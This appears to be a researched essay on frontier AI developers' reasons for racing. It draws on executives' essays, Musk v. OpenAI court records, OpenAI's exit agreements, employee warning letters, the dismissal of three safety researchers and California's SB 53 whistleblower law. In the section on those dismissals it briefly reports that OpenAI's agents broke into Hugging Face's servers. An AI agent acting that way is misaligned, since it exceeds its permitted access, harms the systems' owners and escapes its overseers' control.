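OpenAI published figures along with the warning. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves, and that the company had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting between four and eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders can use figures like these to follow how close recursive self-improvement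 is. The figures also show OpenAI speeding up while its chief scientist asks for caution.

Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but has given priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research. Mowshowitz (2026), in his own *An Alien Mind*, would prefer AI that is better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving itself. Pachocki's remark also weakens the plea of necessity, because a company that can choose which abilities to develop has some control over its course.

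Altman writes less about racing as the danger gets closer. In *Machine intelligence*, written in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, says that OpenAI will operate as if the risks are existential, but that stopping development forever is neither possible nor desirable. Amodei said much the same of a pause nearly four years later. Altman did name a circumstance in which OpenAI would stop racing, citing a clause in its charter about helping other organisations with safety, instead of racing them, in the late stages of development. He also argued that building AGI sooner might be safer, because less computing power would have built up by then and later progress would be more gradual. Outsiders can examine this argument for speed, but it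 suited the company.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, Altman writes that "the takeoff has started" and mostly describes how pleasant the future could be. He lists solving alignment as something humanity has to do, but doesn't explain why OpenAI should keep going before anyone has done it. He later called Pachocki's essay an important post. Goertzel (2026), a longtime AI researcher, reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown more cautiously than Altman and Elon Musk did. Goertzel doubts that the slowdown was ever likely to succeed.

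Musk and Hassabis have mostly made their case in interviews, short posts and joint statements, so there is less reasoning to test. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter in favour of a six-month pause, the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI. Two months later Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing such a statement shows that someone accepts the danger, but not how they reconcile that with running a company that adds to it.

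| Essay | Addresses the people at risk? | Admits a wrong or cost? | Gives checkable premises? | Says what would change course? | Answers objections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | Partly, as citizens of democracies | Lists AI companies as a danger | Some, but no overall risk figure | For regulation only, and vaguely | Well on whether the risk is real, briefly on stopping |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Partly | Says that more prudence is needed | A dated forecast | Says what changed his mind | Answers the 2023 call for a pause |
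| Amodei, November 2026 | Partly | Says that leading speeds up the field | Few on the race to the top | "We would stop", with no measure | Briefly on a pause |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Partly | Says that no laboratory is ready | Yes, with company figures | "As needed" | Weighs the case for speed |
| Altman, February 2023 | Humanity in general | Treats the risk as existential | Few | Cites the charter clause | Briefly |

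None of these essays says, in the part defending the strategy, that people who never agreed to the risk have a complaint against the company. Each describes a danger facing humanity and then presents the company as one of those trying to deal with it.

### Do readers hold the authors to their words?

People who defend these essays say that publishing reasons is worth something in itself, because it gives others a standard to apply, which they wouldn't have if executives said nothing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post made this case for the training delay, arguing that Anthropic had announced it so publicly that it could not use the delay as cover for racing without someone inside exposing the deceit. That depends on staff being free to speak, but the general point is sound.

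Readers have applied the standard. Lifland's group published its estimates the day after the November essay, and Mowshowitz went through the essay almost line by line the day after that. Amodei has also kept at least one promise he made in print. In September he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and by late November it had begun working with them.

Elsewhere the results are poorer. Altman wrote in 2023 that it was important for companies like his to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. By September 2026 the legislator Alex Bores was accusing OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat bills that would make audits compulsory. Anthropic had promised unconditionally to hold back unsafe models, but it dropped the promise before anybody could invoke it. In both cases critics quoted the company's words back to it, and the company gave its reasons and carried on.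 It is hard to find a case where a developer slowed down because someone showed that its leader's essay required it, and the only recourse an essay's readers have is to stop believing its author.

Critics also focus mostly on leaders who publish. Amodei has written the most and drawn the most detailed objections, while Musk and Hassabis have given critics less to examine. If the public judged leaders only by the flaws in their essays, executives would be safest writing nothing. Critics can correct for this by counting silence as a failure of all five tests.

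Some critics think essays are the wrong form. They say that no founder of a frontier developer has properly justified the plan, and that anyone growing rich by building something that might kill everyone should at least once publicly debate a serious opponent, such as a prominent scientist who thinks the work should stop. Others answer that an argument's quality doesn't depend on who makes it, so a company's researchers can reply on its behalf. They add that executives would die too, so they have every reason to be careful. But people often talk themselves into risks that could ruin them, especially for glory and money, and a researcher who wins an argument cannot commit the company to anything. An essayist also chooses which objections to raise, whereas an opponent in a debate could ask Amodei what would convince him that Anthropic was not going to build AI safely, and ask again if he didn't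 answer.

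## What do court files and leaks reveal about private reasons for racing?

In the spring of 2026, lawyers questioned three founders of OpenAI under oath in a federal court in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, who helped found the company in 2015, had sued it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. Each side had also obtained documents from the other through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the parties must hand over relevant records. Court filings and blog posts that OpenAI published in its own defence made many of these documents public, including emails from before the company existed.

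Musk donated about $38 million to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission by moving its technology into a for-profit business, as Roytburg explains in *Musk vs. Altman* (2026). The case was about a promise to a donor, but it also made public the founders' private reasons for building AI.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email contains the first two premises of the race argument, more than six months before OpenAI launched.

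In the launch announcement by OpenAI (2015), Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". They wanted a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They did not mention Google or a race.

So the founders really did fear a worse rival, and if anything they expressed that fear more strongly in private. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. Ten years later he said publicly, in testimony, that OpenAI would not exist if Google's co-founder Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy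 in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

The private argument is less developed than the published ones, however. Altman's email gives no reason to think that Google would do it worse, and the released emails contain almost no discussion of whether a new competitor would make Google hurry. An early sign that Google might react came on the day of OpenAI's launch, when Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Competition over staff need not have affected how carefully either laboratory worked, but the founders knew from the first day that their rival was watching them.

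In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk put the chance that DeepMind would create "a deep mind" within two or three years at probably more than 10%, and added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This rule may be sensible for a business that wants to stay alert, but it is a dangerous basis for claiming that a race is necessary. American analysts who overestimated the Soviet missile force believed their figures, whereas someone who follows Musk's rule overestimates rivals on purpose and will therefore find a race necessary more often than it is.

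In the May email, Altman promised that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". A month later he proposed holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, partly because he suspected that more people would support it by then. The delay may have been good tactics, but people who say they have to race should be trying to change the circumstances that compel them. The founders planned to enter the race before asking for rules.

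Altman also suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Altman, Musk and three other technology entrepreneurs would govern it, and where it was unclear what the good of the world required, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied, "Agree on all". OpenAI did not adopt this plan. But when the public read in December that AI should be an extension of individual human wills, they had no way of knowing that the founders had considered leaving such decisions to five men.

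### Openness as a way to recruit

OpenAI promised in its launch announcement to strongly encourage researchers to publish their work and to share any patents with the world. Three weeks later, someone whose name is redacted in the court files wrote to Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger, and pointed him to an essay making that case. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders.

In his reply on 2 January 2016, Sutskever accepted that if dangerous AI was easier to build than safe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of computing power. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment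 purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

This exchange doesn't prove that the openness was a pretence, though people often quote it as proof. Sutskever's reason for closing later was safety, and it resembles Bostrom's argument that publishing methods lets careless rivals catch up. The founders also didn't keep the plan entirely to themselves. In March 2016 Brockman drafted, and Musk approved, an answer for a fact checker at *Wired* magazine. Brockman wrote that giving research away was best in the short term but that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology".

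The draft for *Wired* did not mention recruitment as a reason for sharing research, and that omission matters more than the change of plan. Researchers were giving up higher salaries elsewhere, some of them because they believed in open science. A recruit who learned that OpenAI was sharing its work partly to hire people like her might have reconsidered joining. Under Kant's test, a policy is suspect if it works less well once people know the reason for it.

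OpenAI's founders wrote the launch announcement with hiring in mind. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk told Altman three days before it came out. He had earlier proposed announcing $1 billion in funding, rather than a figure closer to $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He said the commitment was real because he would cover whatever the others did not give. OpenAI announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. By November 2017, according to Brockman's notes, Musk was complaining that he had supplied 70% of the cash and that people named on the website had contributed nothing.

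Even OpenAI's published words have changed. The day after the launch, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI as wanting AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) has the same wording. In the copy now on OpenAI's website, the sentence ends at "as possible". The missing word, "safely", was the only one in the sentence that warned readers that safety might limit openness, and the page carries no note of the change. Anyone comparing a company's conduct with its old promises therefore needs a copy of those promises that the company does not control.

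### Who would be in charge

In 2016 a reporter wanted Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had dismissed Musk's fears about AI. Musk wrote in his answer that the world should make sure AI's power was "not controlled by any one company or person", and that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI for this reason.

The next year, the founders realised they would need far more money than donors were likely to give, and began to discuss forming a for-profit company. In September 2017 Musk told Sutskever that he himself would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected his influence to fall quickly to about a quarter as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members.

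Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting, but on 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, so they told Musk it would be a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that the negotiations had shown them absolute control mattered a great deal to him.

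The race argument depends on "our" hands being safer than other people's, and this email shows that two founders who had worked closely with Musk for nearly two years were unsure that his were. They also doubted Altman. They could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. The public would want answers to the same questions. Altman may have answered them elsewhere, but his emailed reply was a single line saying that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

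They also criticised themselves, admitting that they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years drive their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their shares were good enough, and had kept quiet about their worries because they feared losing him as a partner. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

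The founders also voiced fear of China in the same months. On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plans for AI and wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", which was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and sketched a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018 and then, at some unknown date, to a government project. As the word "another" implies, China was a further argument for a change the founders were already considering. By Brockman's account, Musk had said eight days before he forwarded the article that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure.

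### Brockman's notes

The most damaging documents in the case are notes that Brockman typed for himself, which Musk's lawyers called a diary. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted them at length in the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating with Musk, Brockman wrote that this was their only chance to get away from Musk, and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, the day of a meeting with Musk, he wrote that he and Sutskever truly wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that it would be nice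 to be making the billions.

The public still knew OpenAI as the organisation that had set out to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". Altman and Brockman had also each let Musk know in September that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit. In January 2018 Brockman told him that OpenAI would try its best to remain one, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". Brockman may have meant this sincerely, but "tool" is an odd word for a principle. Musk had used similar language in September, when he told his colleagues that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground" as they moved away from being a nonprofit.

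OpenAI responded the day after the judge's ruling with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which accused Musk of cherry-picking and printed longer extracts. One of its examples is hard to dispute. Musk's lawyers had written that he insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour, but they left out the second half of his sentence, which hurt his case. In the notes of the call, the sentence continues "and is B-corp or C-corp or something", and Musk was asking how to stop being only a nonprofit.

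The extra context also makes it possible to read "then it was a lie" as Brockman reminding himself not to lie. Right after writing those words, he drafted what the founders should tell Musk, including that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. According to OpenAI, Musk was demanding a formal commitment, with two more board seats for himself and a promise that the others would not leave for a time. Brockman and Sutskever did not accept, because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then create a for-profit company without his approval.

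That explanation of the sentence is plausible, but it fits less well with another sentence from the same day, in which Brockman predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". A person can refuse to sign a false commitment and still leave someone with a false impression. OpenAI did not discuss the line about $1 billion in its reply.

Some of this troubled Brockman, who wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, calling that "pretty morally bankrupt". He felt the force of a moral rule while looking for a way round it, a conflict Walzer would recognise. But in the notes that the two sides have published, Brockman worries only about wronging Musk and does not ask what OpenAI might owe to the people who would live with the technology.

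Brockman could want a billion dollars and still sincerely fear Google. People commonly have several motives, and in 2017 he had more reliable ways to get rich. But both motives gave him reason to do the same thing, so neither he nor anyone else could easily tell which one he was acting on. In May 2026 he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, almost thirty times the sum in his notes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer asked why he had not donated most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, a question he would have avoided by agreeing in 2017 to forfeit such gains.

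One document in the case is a message from Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. After Altman told Microsoft in March 2018 that OpenAI planned a commercial venture, Scott wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no feud with anyone involved and was writing at the time, so his surprise is good evidence of how OpenAI had presented itself.

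By then OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm, saying that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and that investors' returns would be capped. The judge recorded that the cap was "north of $250 billion" and that the nonprofit would share only in returns beyond it. She saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details. But a draft of the announcement that Altman sent Musk limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their money, so a careful reader could have guessed the scale of the cap.

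### What the court decided

Gonzalez Rogers saw the emails early in the case. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the lawsuit continued. She found the emails "highly suggestive" but considered it "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

Her ruling of January 2026 was on OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial. A judge considering such a request must interpret the evidence in favour of the side resisting it. So when she wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive Musk, she meant that a jury might reasonably think so, without finding so herself.

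She then limited what the jury could hear about the dangers of AI. Musk wanted to call Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed him to testify that AI carries substantial risks and that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite them. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, largely because he had cited other people's estimates of the chance of extinction without analysing them or adopting them as his own. This was a reasonable application of the rules of evidence, but it kept the jury from hearing those estimates, on which the race argument depends.

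The Durango Herald reported that the judge told the lawyers before jurors arrived one day, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." When Musk's side raised the possibility that everyone could die, she called it ironic that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite these risks, according to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die as a result*. Much of the testimony was about character instead. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, and Altman replied that he had heard people say that.

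On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the time limit as three years. Musk had filed in August 2024, so he could not rely on wrongs he had discovered, or should have discovered, before August 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot. Musk called the outcome a calendar technicality and said he would appeal.

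The jurors therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise. They also did not reach OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Under that rule, someone who behaved badly in a matter may not ask a court for help with it. OpenAI invoked it because Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. The rule has little to do with Walzer's problem of dirty hands, despite the similar name.

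OpenAI also claimed necessity. Its lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Testing that claim would have meant asking whether OpenAI needed to compete at the front, whether it could have raised enough money another way, and whether its competing had made anyone safer. The jury considered none of these questions. Even if Musk had sued in time, it would have been deciding what OpenAI owed a donor. A finding that OpenAI had kept its promises to Musk, or had deceived him, would not have settled whether its racing was justified or reckless.

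### Lawsuits as a source of disclosure

The case had advantages over essays and safety reports as evidence of why leaders race. The founders wrote most of these documents without expecting outsiders to read them. Neither side could freely withhold embarrassing records, and the judge refused most of the requests to seal material that she received in March 2026. Because they were opponents, each side also had a reason to publish what the other left out, as OpenAI did with the notes of Musk's call.

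Musk and OpenAI also both had interests to promote. Musk runs a competing AI company, and OpenAI maintains a web page of material against him, where it accuses him of jealousy and harassment. Neither had a reason to publish emails showing that everybody had behaved sensibly. Parts of the released emails remain blacked out, and some thoughts were never written down. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather not put his ideas about fundraising and hardware in an email. The lack of any serious discussion in the emails of how OpenAI's entry would affect Google therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the founders never had one.

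The disclosure also came late. Altman's email of May 2015 became public about nine years after he wrote it, and Brockman's notes took more than eight years. By then OpenAI was one of the leaders of the race, and its founders' reasons for entering could no longer help anyone decide whether they should enter.

Very few people could have brought such a case. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that donors generally cannot sue a charity for changing course. Gonzalez Rogers let Musk sue because California's courts allow suits by people with a special interest in a charitable trust, and she held that a donor who sets up a trust has such an interest. The same courts have been wary of letting the general public sue, to protect charities from harassment. A person whose only complaint is that OpenAI might cause her death would not qualify. State attorneys general can act for the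 public, but those of California and Delaware examined OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and did not object.

Musk could also have settled at any point, and Brunson thought he might do so to protect his reputation. The documents already in the court files would have stayed public, but nobody would have questioned the founders about them in front of a jury.

Executives at other companies may conclude that they should not keep a diary. If so, the case will have made future decisions harder to examine and punished the people who write down their thoughts most honestly. Requiring developers to keep minutes of decisions about speed and safety, and to preserve them for a regulator, would remove much of the incentive to avoid keeping a diary, because the decisions would be recorded anyway.

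No comparable collection of private papers exists for Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Musk's own xAI. Gonzalez Rogers allowed questions about xAI's structure and its competition with OpenAI, but refused to let the case become a smaller trial of xAI. OpenAI's founders look worse in the available documents partly because they fell out and one of them could afford to sue, so we can't tell from those documents whether they were more or less ambitious than their rivals.

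## What happens to accountability when employees cannot speak freely?

Some of the emails in Musk's lawsuit were about nine years old when the public read them, and no similar lawsuit has opened the files of OpenAI's rivals. Employees can say much sooner whether a company's stated reasons for racing are its real ones. For example, an engineer who was in the meeting where her chief executive cut short safety tests knows whether anyone mentioned a rival's launch date. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable to the public.

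Employees are imperfect witnesses. Most see only part of the company, many own shares in it, and some leave with a grudge. Outsiders can allow for this by comparing several accounts, but only if the employees are free to give them.

When employees are free to speak, their silence is also evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and then ten people leave it. Assume that nobody who leaves a careful company complains in public, while each person who leaves a careless one has a 30% chance of doing so. If all ten say nothing, the outsider can be about 97% confident that the company is careful. If all ten had to promise never to criticise it, she learns nothing from their silence and should stay at 50%. If she doesn't know about the promise, she will still be 97% confident, but without justification.

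### OpenAI's exit papers

When several people who worked on safety at OpenAI left in May 2024, outsiders wondered why they said so little. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, attributed this to a non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff, in which they promised not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. In a passage that Willison reproduced, Piper added that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

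Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned. Business Insider explained that people who join start-ups often accept a lower salary in return for equity. OpenAI was therefore threatening to reclaim pay for work its employees had already done. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, called such a threat "egregious and unusual".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June he told the New York Times that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI (quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). A former colleague who had signed could have shared that opinion but would have risked losing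 a large sum of money by voicing it.

The day after Piper's article, Altman posted that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that the company was changing its exit papers. Gizmodo reported that he apologised for the clause and said he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

Four days later Vox published some of the documents behind the story. In two cases it reviewed, departing employees had seven days to decide whether to give up their right to criticise the company or possibly millions of dollars. Under one separation letter, staff with vested units were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed that letter, according to the extract Hasnain posted. In a leaked message to employees, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, said his team had noticed it about a month earlier,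 and took the blame for the delay.

Altman signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that managed the equity. Several passages in them gave OpenAI very wide power over former employees' stakes. By signing, he approved that power, whether or not he knew how his staff were using it. His signature doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives sign long legal documents that they haven't read closely. But ignorance would also count against him when he asks the public to trust his company with a far more dangerous power.

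Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where it had agreed not to criticise them in return. That July Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also contained such promises, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

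The same month, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal regulators, and to waive any government reward for reporting. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct reports of possible violations of securities law. Sayidali and colleagues trace these rules to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when lawmakers responded to the ways financial firms had bought silence. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports. If the allegation was accurate, the agreements restricted even confidential reports to an authority that could investigate them, which is harder to defend than a ban on talking to newspapers.

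### The right to warn

Kokotajlo was one of thirteen people who signed the *Right to Warn* letter on 4 June 2024. William Saunders, whose principles for people racing to AGI came up earlier, was another. Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

Hilton and colleagues asked the companies for four things:

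- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics through their vested equity
- to set up a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff raise such concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

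The signatories qualified their last request because it would require a company to tolerate the release of its own secrets. They accepted that people should avoid revealing more than necessary and should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go directly to the public. The letter described no particular model or incident, so readers could not use it to check whether any company was being reckless. The signatories were seeking permission for people to supply that evidence.

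### A letter that the bosses signed

Two years later, far more staff put their names to a warning. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 employees of frontier companies had signed an appeal to the American government by 28 July 2026. The appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has since reached 1,171 signatories, including 394 from OpenAI. They warned that AI research might soon be automated, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the government to support international work on the technology and institutions the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier".

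The signatories partly endorse the race argument, since they write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But they treat this pressure as something governments could change. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down.

The letter is poor evidence that staff can speak freely, because its signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. An employee takes little risk by agreeing with her chief executive, and the signatories criticised no company. They asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down. The letter is better evidence about the leaders, since signing it was a small step towards changing the circumstances that they say compel them to race.

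### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had invited to examine how its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing" as the open letter used it.

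OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not say publicly what any of them had done.

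The three gave their own accounts in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

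Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove her access when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, they say, she told the executive within minutes.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI replied that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. "Beyond" suggests that some of it did involve that work. If so, Korbak was at least partly right about what the company held against him. This doesn't show that he behaved properly, since even a bank clerk whose job is to talk to auditors isn't allowed to give them every customer's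 file. METR, which would know what Korbak told it, declined to comment.

Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its policies while the work went on. If that is accurate, the company may have punished people for breaking rules that were not settled when they acted. In their letter, they ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

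OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the charges, such as the privacy of other employees or the chance of a lawsuit, but neither would prevent it from telling the three people concerned what the charges are. It could also let an outside reviewer examine the evidence and report whether the rules existed, whether the three broke them, and whether OpenAI had treated other staff the same way. Without such a review, colleagues who want to keep their jobs have a reason to tell evaluators as little as possible, even if OpenAI acted for the reasons it gave.

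In a memo that OpenAI showed to NPR, one of its research leaders wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. Some staff do raise concerns in public, but Pachocki is a senior executive, and Hubinger, who has been at least as blunt, works for Anthropic.

These were not OpenAI's first disputed dismissals that year. Sayidali and colleagues describe how the company dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues note that retaliation is hard to prove in such cases.

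### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks, is also the main American law protecting people who report dangers at AI companies. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, any employee may report a breach of the law to a government agency, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Nobody yet knows how many people count as covered. It might be everyone who works on information security or just a few members of the safety team.

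In the invented example, an executive cancelled two weeks of safety tests. If her company's framework had promised those tests, any employee could report her and the law would forbid the company to retaliate. If it had promised only "appropriate testing", the law would protect only a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific, substantial and large enough to count as catastrophic under the law. This law would not protect a contractor who had helped to run the tests, although developers often use contractors for such work. Nor does it explicitly protect anyone who goes to a newspaper, even if the danger is imminent.

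The Institute for Law & AI points out that, read literally, SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries makes a risk of 49 deaths too small to report. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant danger to even one person. SB 53 also leaves out some very large harms. It might not cover an employee who warned that a customer was about to use a model for a huge cyberattack, because its definition includes only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

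The law requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform its board about reports every quarter. If the board does nothing, a covered employee can go to the state's attorney general, who may be unable to act on the warning because the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law.

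California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. Anthropic earned about that much every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The whistleblower can also sue for damages, and the law shifts much of the burden of proof to the company. A lawsuit is a more serious deterrent than the fine if the employee can afford to wait for a verdict.

SB 53 would have made part of OpenAI's 2024 agreement unlawful. Under the text on FindLaw, a developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from making these reports to the authorities. A company could still ask them to promise never to criticise it in public. The statute also leaves private evaluators off the list of people covered employees may report to, and it doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation. If a developer punished an employee for being too frank with METR, she would have trouble showing that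 the law covered the conversation.

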